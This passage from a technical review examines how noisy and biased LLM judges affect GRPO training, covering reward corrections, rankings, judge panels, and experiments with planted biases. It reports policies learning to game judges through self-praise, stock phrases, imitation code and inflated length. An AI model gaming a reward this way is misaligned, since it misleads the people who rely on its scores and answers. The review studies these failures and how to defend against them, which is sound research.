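A check by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that the smaller gains may be due to chance. They trained with GRPO and the corrected rewards but left the divisor unchanged. In theory this is equivalent to ordinary GRPO, so accuracy should not have changed, but it fell from 76.47 to 72.82 with the Llama-based reward model and rose from 72.37 to 73.13 with AceMath. The 3.7-point drop is larger than every gain for Qwen in the table and probably reflects variation between runs, though the researchers take it as confirmation that both parts of the method are necessary.

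When they flipped correct rewards at random, the correction also raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy to 71.04, above the 65.69 it reached with error-free rewards. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Run-to-run variation could also explain the gain, since the correction is designed only to match the error-free update on average.

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean reward removes the correction's constant term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.70 for AceMath. Like a wider rating scale, this strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. A fair test would compare the correction with an uncorrected run that divides the penalty's weight by 1.70 and multiplies the learning rate by 1.70.

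The correction could be more useful for a rubric whose criteria have different error rates, because those differences distort the criteria's relative weights. Dividing each criterion's verdict by its own value of 1 − a − b would restore the intended weights. El Mansouri and colleagues did not test this, and their real scorers were trained reward models rather than prompted judges.

### Errors that follow the policy's own mistakes

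The correction assumes that a scorer's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all prompts throughout training. The correction also assumes that error rates measured on altered answers apply to the policy's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot than a changed number.

Gupta and Joshi describe a related method, forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10 per cent of rejected answers to a small language model for a second check. When a program rejected correct answers because of their format, forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2.

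Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on harder errors, with half of the answer keys replaced by wrong answers that the model tended to give. Forward correction did no better overall than plain GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rates, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Four other variants, including Dr. GRPO and methods that change the clipping or discard tied groups, also did no better. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

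Forward correction also gave no consistent benefit on the database-query task, where the errors came from human annotators. Models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 per cent less accurate than models trained on corrected data, and one did significantly worse than it did with plain GRPO.

The method fails because it assumes an average error rate for the whole dataset. That rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong keys, so the algorithm treats the verdicts on those questions like all the others. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger, which is the more dangerous case for a language-model judge.

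### Replacing scores with rankings

Some methods use only the order of the scores, not their size. *GOPO* (2026) calculates advantages from each response's rank in its group, so a stray 10 among seven 5s has the same effect as a stray 6. The paper trained Qwen3-8B to write summaries, using scores from a reward model. After 100 steps, the GOPO policy won 52 per cent of comparisons with the final GRPO policy, which suggests somewhat faster learning.

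*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare responses in pairs instead of scoring them. Each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of others it beats, and GRPO then computes advantages as usual. A group of eight responses requires 28 comparisons. The method randomises which response comes first in each pair, because judges can favour a position.

The comparisons can contradict each other, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. To resolve such cycles, the judge repeats each comparison several times, and the algorithm builds a ranking that keeps the preferences with the most votes where possible. Removing this step lowered win rates on AlpacaEval2, a set of chat requests, by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

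In a second version, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses, which the starting model writes before training. Wang and colleagues present this as the more efficient option, but for a group of eight responses it needs fewer comparisons only if there are three or fewer anchors. They used eight anchors, which means 64 comparisons per group. Training with anchors was still faster in their experiments.

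They trained Llama-3.1-8B with judges of similar size, which they had trained on about 40,000 human preferences. The baseline reward was the judge's probability that a response would be preferred to one reference response from the current policy. GPT-5 did the final evaluation on AlpacaEval2.

| Reward | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 8.2 | 33.2 | 42.0 |
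| Judge's probability | 10.5 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Ranking within the group | 13.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Ranking within the group, 8 votes | 15.2 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Comparison with anchors | 10.6 | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Comparison with anchors, 8 votes | 11.8 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

The extra comparisons don't explain the improvement. With a smaller judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of judge calls, and it reached at most 32.8 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4 for ranking within the group and 35.8 for anchors.

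However, the judge's probabilities were a weak baseline. When Wang and colleagues trained a similar judge to rate single responses after written reasoning, 88 per cent of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Such scores barely separate two good responses. The experiment shows that rankings are better than these probabilities, but it doesn't compare rankings with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. *ArenaRL* (2026), which uses tournaments to train agents for tasks such as travel planning, gives a similar reason for ranking: scores for single responses bunch in a narrow range. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses tournaments for long-form writing.

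Ranking responses limits how much one lucky response can affect the policy. In a strict ranking of eight, the best response gets an advantage of 1.53, whereas with scores it could get up to 2.65. But a strict ranking has no ties, so even eight equally good responses produce a full-strength random update. Comparing responses with anchors allows ties, although the policy stops learning from a group once every response in it beats every anchor.

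Ranking assumes that the judge compares responses more reliably than it scores them, and that its errors in different comparisons partly cancel. Errors from a consistent preference don't cancel, so if the judge prefers longer answers, the longest response can win all seven of its comparisons. Repeating the votes makes that result more certain.

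## Does it help to score again or to use several judges?

Averaging several scores for each response reduces judge noise without any change to the optimiser. If the errors in N scores are independent, their average has 1/N of the error variance of a single score. Errors that the scores have in common don't shrink. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two scores,

error variance of the average = (error variance of one score / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

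Dividing N by the last bracket gives the number of independent scores that would be equally precise:

effective number of scores = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose a single score has an error variance of 4. Averaging eight scores with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.5. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the variance falls only to 1.9, which is equivalent to averaging about 2.1 independent scores. Adding more scores with the same correlation can't reduce the variance below 1.6, which is equivalent to averaging 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent scores.

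Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces the noise, which is independent each time, but not the bias, which stays the same. If bias makes up a quarter of the error variance, the correlation ρ between the errors of repeated scores is 0.25, and averaging any number of them cannot reduce the error variance more than averaging four scores with independent errors would. Adding a second judge reduces the bias only where its preferences differ from the first judge's.

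### Scoring again with the same judge

Averaging N scores from one judge multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by N. Patel and colleagues' median prompt has a ratio of about 1.4, so averaging six scores per response would raise it to about 8, roughly the level that matches their conjectured threshold. GRPO's average push toward better responses would then rise from 0.76 to 0.95 of its noise-free strength.

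The developer might gain more by using the extra judge calls to score new responses. By the earlier estimate, detecting the effect of a text feature takes 1 + 1/(N × SNR) times as many responses, if each is scored N times, as it would with noise-free scores. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.4, scoring each response twice instead of once requires 21 per cent fewer responses but 58 per cent more judge calls. At a ratio of 0.25, it requires 40 per cent fewer responses and 20 per cent more calls. Repeated scoring therefore makes most sense when the judge is very noisy, or when responses cost much more to generate than to score.

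Like probability-weighted scores, averages of repeated scores rarely tie exactly, so almost tied groups remain a problem.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how repeated scoring affects a judge's accuracy. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge must score the correct response above three others. The judges scored each response from 1 to 10 at temperature 1. The table gives results for three OpenAI models, with costs relative to scoring each response once with the largest model.

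| Judge | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, mean of eight | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight scores cost less than eight times as much as one because the provider charges for reading the prompt and response only once. About 70 per cent of the gain came from the first three scores. Even at temperature 0, eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent. The choice of judge also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, reached 84.8 per cent with eight scores at a cost of 1.3.

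Much of the improvement comes from breaking ties, which Lail and Markham counted as wrong. With one score per response, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4 per cent of examples and chose a wrong response outright on 7.9 per cent. With eight scores, ties fell to 4.5 per cent, but outright mistakes rose to 14.0 per cent. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, settling ties by coin toss would have given an accuracy of about 82 per cent with one score and 84 per cent with eight. In GRPO, a tie favours neither response, so this smaller gain is probably the better guide to training.

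Unlike Lail and Markham, Patel and colleagues trained a policy, and they gained one to three percentage points from repeated scoring.

### Using repeated verdicts to drop criteria

Repeated verdicts also show which rubric criteria a judge can assess consistently. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b decide five times whether each response met each criterion. Their policies wrote 16 responses per prompt.

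Suppose half the responses have a 90 per cent chance of passing a criterion each time the judge checks it, and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. The signal is the variance of these chances, 0.09. The noise in a single verdict has an average variance of 0.15, so the signal makes up 0.09/0.24, or 38 per cent, of the total variance. Averaging five verdicts cuts the noise variance to 0.03 and raises the signal's share to 75 per cent.

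The method keeps a criterion if this share is probably at least half, and otherwise removes it from the reward for the whole group. Sixteen responses give only a rough estimate of the share, so the method uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that it is at least half. If there is too little evidence to decide, the criterion stays.

The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts but kept every criterion. Dropping the unreliable criteria raised the average score on five test sets from 30.6 to 33.7 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 43.9 to 47.5 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. Yin and colleagues ran each setting three times, and the gains were much larger than the variation between runs. This is the best evidence so far that repeated judging can improve a trained policy.

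It provides less evidence about averaging alone. Going from five verdicts to seven changed the results by at most 0.54 points, and made them worse in three of four cases. But the experiment that varied the number of verdicts changed the averaging and the filtering together, because consistency can't be measured from a single verdict.

The filter also removes important criteria from the reward if they are hard for the judge to assess and the developer hasn't protected them. The policy can then ignore those criteria. A consistent bias easily passes the filter. Yin and colleagues found that running the judge at temperature 0 made its scores steadier but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15 per cent, compared with letting it reason at length.

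### Nine judges, about two votes

If different judges made unrelated mistakes, a panel could average out their biases as well as their noise. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine leading models from seven families. The judges labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common label among 100 people counted as the correct answer.

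The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so

effective number of votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes, and no panel could exceed 2.6 if its judges' errors were this correlated. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Using models from different companies helped little, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors.

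The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. On the original RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and the best judge beat the panel by 2.8 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. A panel can still be a reasonable choice when the best judge is unknown, since identifying it requires correct answers.

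*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of newer judges overlap even more. On RewardBench 2, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges worth 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. Weaker judges can lower a panel's accuracy even if they make different mistakes, because they may make too many. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

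These correlations compare judges' errors across many items. None of these studies measured whether judges make the same errors about responses to a single prompt, which is what matters for GRPO.

### Training on a panel's verdicts

At least three studies have trained policies with combined judges, although Gupta and Joshi's survey lists them as untested in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four small models assessed solutions to school maths problems, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes". This reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

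Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges, set to be strict, tended to doubt answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected the correct answers for ten or eleven of the twelve such capitals that a policy got right in training. On new questions, the policies then refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the capitals of former states that they had known before training. Training with single judges had a similar effect, so the extra votes gave almost no protection.

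Earlier work on trained reward models found the same limit. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) reduced reward hacking with ensembles but couldn't eliminate it, because the members had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the members share a bias, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one that the biased average reward favours.

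### The same rubrics under five judges

The third study, by Liu and colleagues, also measures how much the choice of a single judge matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical questions and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, changing only the judge between runs. Each run lasted 100 steps, with eight prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty.

They tested the policies on all 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. Because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade most of the responses.

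| Judge used in training | GPT-4o-mini's grade | GLM-5.3-Flash's grade |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
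| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Training with the best single judge produced a policy 4.3 points better than training with the worst, which improved the untrained policy by 3.9 points. The choice of judge can therefore matter as much as whether to train at all. But *QUBRIC* (2026), which also kept the training data fixed and changed the judge, found that three judges produced policies of comparable quality.

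The plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores gave 0.307, 3.1 points worse than DeepSeek alone. This is expected if one judge is less accurate, because averaging brings in its errors along with its information.

### Weighting by confidence and dropping disagreements

Liu and colleagues' own method, RaRE, adds two steps. The first multiplies each judge's probability-weighted rating by a confidence, which depends on the variance of the judge's probabilities across the ratings 1 to 5:

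confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

reward = (confidence₁ × rating₁ + confidence₂ × rating₂) / (5 × (confidence₁ + confidence₂))

Suppose DeepSeek puts all its probability on a 4, while GPT-4o-mini puts half on a 2 and half on a 4. DeepSeek's rating is 4 with a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. GPT-4o-mini's rating is 3 with a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The confidence-weighted average is 5.5/1.5, or 3.67, rather than the plain average of 3.5, and the reward is 0.73.

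The second step leaves out responses on which the judges strongly disagree:

disagreement = |rating₁ − rating₂| / 4

In the example, the disagreement is 1/4, or 0.25. The threshold for medical questions was 0.30, a gap of 1.2 points, so the method keeps the response. If GPT-4o-mini had put all its probability on a 2, the disagreement would have been 0.5, and the method would have replaced the response's reward with the mean reward of the responses it kept in that group. That would have made its advantage zero, so the response would have had no direct effect on the update.

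With both steps, the policy reached 0.364, 2.5 points higher than with the best single judge. It also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading, by 2.3 points. The result for the filtered pair of Gemini and DeepSeek was less convincing, because GLM-5.3-Flash graded it below DeepSeek alone.

The two judges in the run that scored 0.364 cost $4.46. A run with the larger GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and scored 0.335, so two cheap judges can be better value than one expensive judge.

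It is hard to say whether the confidence weighting or the filter produced the gain. Confidence weighting without the filter scored 0.330, lower than either judge alone. The filter with only GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reward gave 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without it. The filter with both judges' whole-number scores gave 0.295. The two steps may work only in combination, but an unusually good training run would produce the same pattern.

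### How much could be luck?

The 95 per cent interval for the 0.364 result runs from 0.353 to 0.374, entirely above the best single judge's interval of 0.329 to 0.349. Liu and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the HealthBench prompts, so the intervals show how much the score might change with different prompts, but not how much it might change if the training were repeated.

Their test of different thresholds suggests that this second kind of variation is large. They trained the Gemini and DeepSeek pair with five settings and scored the policies on a subset of 1,000 prompts. Responses in this test stopped at 1,024 tokens, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the full set. (The gpt-oss-120b policy, whose responses had grown very long, scored 0.322 on the full set and 0.208 here.)

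| Threshold | Responses dropped | Score on the 1,000-prompt subset |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Runs probably differ by several points for no systematic reason, since it is hard to see why dropping 2 per cent of the responses would lower the score by 4.1 points when dropping 5 per cent raises it by 1.6. The other pair's results were just as erratic. On half of the full HealthBench set, it scored 0.235 with a threshold of 0.25 and 0.365 with a threshold of 0.30.

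Liu and colleagues chose the 0.30 threshold on that half and confirmed it on the other half, where the policy scored 0.362. This guards against a threshold that happens to suit particular prompts, but not against a lucky training run, because the same trained policy answered both halves. If runs do vary this much, part of the 4.3-point spread between single judges could also be luck.

For science, Liu and colleagues did repeat the training, with five runs per setting. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and reported results on half of them. Their method reached 0.412 with a threshold of 0.40, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference they acknowledge isn't statistically significant. When they tested one policy per setting on all 198 questions, with the answer options in ten different orders, the method scored 39.3 per cent and the best single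 judges 38.4. The untrained policy scored 37.0, so training produced little improvement with any judge. DeepSeek, almost the best single judge for medicine, was the worst for science in the five-run test.

### When the judge in the minority is right

Judges can disagree even when a response is easy to score. One training question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required the answer to say no. The policy wrote that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. DeepSeek was right, but the filter removed the response, so the policy got no penalty for a serious mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

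Such cases may be common. In four runs with this pair of judges, the filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6 per cent of the removed responses. Much of the disagreement the filter detects may therefore be GPT-4o-mini's general leniency, which GRPO would have cancelled anyway. Subtracting each judge's group mean before comparing the ratings would remove that constant difference and leave the disagreements about which responses are better. Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

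## When does a judge's bias take over training?

A biased judge doesn't always produce a biased policy. Training can reinforce a feature only if it already appears in some of the policy's responses and raises their scores often enough to stand out from everything else that affects the score. This is hard to study with ordinary judges because their preferences overlap. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, therefore planted biases of known size.

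Their set-up, called CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

reward = clean score + α × (1 if the response has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The clean score runs from 0 to 1, and a second judge checks for the feature. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so a mediocre response with the feature could earn as much as a perfect one without it. The "clean" judge may itself be biased, so two of the researchers graded a sample of responses. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

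Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. One dataset was HealthBench's medical questions, and the other, VerInstruct, contains instructions with explicit constraints. On each they tried four biases, one per run:

- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "feel free" at the end of a medical answer or "empower" in a VerInstruct response.
- **Tone:** a warm or reassuring closing.
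- **Self-praise:** a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed three-part structure.

### Six of the eight biases took hold

Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of the top-scoring responses had each passed its own threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. Their lowest threshold for the average bonus was 0.08, which, with α at 0.5, is reached when 16 per cent of responses have the feature.

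The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a related test, either HealthBench itself or IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Training data and planted bias | Exploitation began (range over thresholds) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | | |
| Before training | – | 42.8 |
| No bias | – | 47.4 |
| Tone | step 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
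| Lexical | step 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | step 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| Format | never | – |
| **VerInstruct** | | |
| Before training | – | 31.7 |
| No bias | – | 33.3 |
| Lexical | step 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| Format | step 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | step 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| Tone | never | – |

On both datasets, the policy began exploiting the self-praise bias last, and that bias did the most damage. On HealthBench, unbiased training gained 4.6 points, while training with the self-praise bias left the policy 6.7 points worse than before training. The tone and lexical biases removed most of the gain but still left the policy slightly better than before training. On VerInstruct, all three exploited biases left the policy worse than before training.

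This could easily have gone unnoticed on a general test. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests graded by a language model, the policy with the VerInstruct self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

### Features that accompany good answers

To explain the different starting times, Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. They counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5.

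Suppose 20 of 100 good responses end with a reassuring sentence, as do 10 of 100 poor ones. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for good responses and 10/90, or about 0.11, for poor ones, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. When the ratio is above 1, training for quality alone tends to make the feature more common, and the bonus speeds this up. When the ratio is below 1, training for quality alone tends to make the feature less common.

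In order of starting time, the odds ratios were 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 on HealthBench, and 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 on VerInstruct. On both datasets, the more strongly a feature was associated with good answers, the earlier it took hold. That order would occur on both datasets by chance once in 36 times. But there are only six runs, and the two latest starts were both for self-praise, which may be slow for some other reason. Gupta and Joshi list CHERRL among results that rest on a single training seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

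### What the policy can already write

The policy also has to be able to produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it succeeded in all 300 trials for the lexical feature, in 98.7 per cent for tone and in 95 per cent for self-praise, but in only 66 per cent for the three-part format. The format bias also spread much more slowly than the others once exploitation had begun.

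A policy that can produce a feature on request won't necessarily learn to exploit a judge's bias toward it. On VerInstruct, the policy could write a warm closing almost every time it was asked, yet it never exploited the tone bias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since few people end a constrained writing task with a blessing. If a feature appears in one response in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain it, and the bonus has no effect in the other groups, whatever its size. The policy might still have learned to exploit the bias in a longer run.

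In a task with checkable answers, the effect of planted errors also depends on what the policy produces. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and altered the program that checked the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that correct answers fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the program accepted any response containing "python". When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent.

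The difference came from the style of response that accompanied each word. Responses with "Certainly" mostly opened with the word and kept their correct working. Responses with "python" turned into imitation code followed by an invented output, so training replaced the arithmetic. CHERRL's policies may have lost quality for the same reason. In principle, they could have kept their good answers and added a phrase to earn the bonus, but rewarding a feature can also reinforce the style of answer it appears in.

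Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in these experiments grew with the product of how often the trigger appeared at the start and how large an advantage it brought. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Such a trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, so a policy that already solves more than half the problems would lower its reward by giving up correct answers for it.

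The checker's overall error rate did not predict the outcome well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, even though the error rate was higher. Errors that penalise a feature did less harm, because the policy could avoid the feature. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, the models stopped using it and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker.

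These were pass/fail rewards, so a trigger could not raise the score of an answer that was already correct. CHERRL adds its bonus to both good and bad responses. Some judges can even be made to accept empty answers, which are among the easiest outputs for a policy to learn.

### Does a smaller bonus prevent exploitation?

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and compared these values on only two of the biases. The table shows when the feature reached a given share of responses.

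| Bonus α | "Feel free" closing (HealthBench): 20%, 40%, 60% | Three-part format (VerInstruct): 20%, 25%, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | steps 139, 151, 168 | steps 171, 227, 311 |
| 0.5 | steps 93, 103, 111 | steps 171, 224, 311 |
| 1.0 | steps 80, 91, 100 | steps 169, 218, 312 |

The model still exploited the smallest bonus in both cases. This bonus delayed the "feel free" closing by 46 steps compared with the main setting, and the closing then took 29 steps instead of 18 to spread from 20 to 60 per cent. The smallest bonus had no visible effect on the three-part format.

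α appears to have a stronger effect than this when measured by the official starting points, which for the format bias were steps 316, 301 and 262 as the bonus grew. But the thresholds for the average bonus are fixed amounts of reward, so a larger bonus passes them sooner even if the feature spreads at the same speed. To reach an average of 0.08, 27 per cent of responses must earn the bonus if it is 0.3, but only 8 per cent if it is 1.0.

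GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which helps explain why the size of the bonus mattered so little. Suppose one response in a group of eight has the feature that earns the bonus, its quality is average for the group, and the scores without the bonus have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its advantage is then 1.2 with a bonus of 0.3, 1.7 with 0.5 and 2.3 with 1.0. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 therefore less than doubles the advantage, which cannot exceed 2.65 however large the bonus is.

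That can't explain why α had no effect on the format bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed of the format's spread to how hard it was for the policy to write. The format may instead have been spreading for reasons unrelated to the bonus, which the comparison can't rule out because it has no run with α at zero.

Wang and colleagues also say that features with lower odds ratios took hold later at every value of α, but their figures support this only at α = 0.5. The "feel free" closing had a lower odds ratio than the format at both α = 0.3 (0.79 against 0.88) and α = 1.0 (0.87 against 0.95), yet it took hold far earlier both times. The odds ratio is therefore at best one of several influences on timing.

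All three bonuses were also large. A bonus of 0.3 corresponds to 2.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and many real biases are probably smaller. The experiment shows that reducing a large bias somewhat at best delays the point at which it takes over training. It leaves open whether a policy would learn to exploit a bias of half a point.

### A small bonus in a group of similar responses

There is good reason to worry about a bias of half a point. Suppose a judge adds 0.05, a sixth of the smallest bonus in CHERRL, to any response that ends with a certain phrase. The table compares two groups of eight responses. Each group has four weaker responses and four better ones, and two of each four end with the phrase. In the varied group, the weaker responses deserve 0.50 and the better ones 0.90. In the similar group, they deserve 0.79 and 0.81.

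| Response | Varied group: score | Advantage | Similar group: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no phrase | 0.50 | −1.12 | 0.79 | −1.30 |
| Weaker, with phrase | 0.55 | −0.87 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Better, no phrase | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.56 |
| Better, with phrase | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.30 |

In the varied group, quality accounts for almost all of the variance in scores, and the phrase accounts for 1.5 per cent. In the similar group, the phrase accounts for 86 per cent, so training reinforces weaker responses that have the phrase and discourages better ones that lack it.

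Groups like the second become more common as the policy improves, so a bias that hardly mattered early in training can take over later. Judge noise gives no lasting protection, because it weakens the average push toward the phrase and the push toward quality by the same factor.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps somewhat, because the phrase then makes the same 0.05 difference in both groups instead of a larger one in the similar group. The phrase still outweighs quality in the similar group.

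A strong enough KL penalty can also limit the effect of a small bias. Without the division, a bonus of 0.05 with β at 0.04 multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^(0.05/0.04), or about 3.5, at the theoretical optimum. A phrase that 1 per cent of responses used would then settle at 3.4 per cent. With a bonus of 0.3, it would settle at about 95 per cent. With β at 0.001, even the smaller bonus would put the phrase in almost every response.

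### Longer and longer responses

Length is easier for a policy to exploit than any phrase, because responses in nearly every group already differ in length. *Cliff* (2026) analyzes when GRPO makes responses longer. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the net push on length depends on whether higher-scoring responses are also longer. With a reliable answer checker, responses grow only if correct answers are longer than incorrect ones, and the paper concludes that a policy can't hack such a reward through length alone. That conclusion doesn't hold if a judge gives answers higher scores for being longer.

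In Liu and colleagues' comparison of five judges on medical questions, this happened without any planted bias. The table gives the policy's scores and the length of its responses on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The test cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters.

| Judge used in training | Mean characters | 4,000 characters or more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 1,610 | 4.2% | 0.266 |
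| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with LoRA | 1,629 | 1.4% | 0.295 |

Training with each of the four judges in the table roughly doubled or tripled the length of the responses. Some of the extra text was probably useful, since a fuller medical answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria. The extra length is harder to justify for the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. Training also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so that policy must often have earned its rewards with unfinished answers.

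A length penalty, which lowers the reward of long responses, brought the GPT-4o-mini policy almost back to its original response length. The policy scored 0.314 with the penalty and 0.296 without it, but the test favours short responses because it cuts long ones off. Without a comparison on complete responses, it isn't clear that the penalty would be harmless in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues don't give the penalty's formula.

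LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, also kept responses short, but it may have done so by limiting how much the policy could learn overall. Policies trained with LoRA scored 0.295 whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek or a filtered pair of judges, whereas full training gave 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 respectively.

Two other experiments support using a length correction. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO on preference rewards doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards by length kept it at 1,178 tokens, while the policy's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when the rubric-based reward was used without its length penalty. With plain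 GRPO on the same task, however, responses shrank almost to nothing. A penalty that suits one reward could therefore be harmful with another.

### Editing the scorer

A length penalty targets one known bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting biases one at a time redirects the optimisation toward the others. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct several at once by changing the scorer itself.

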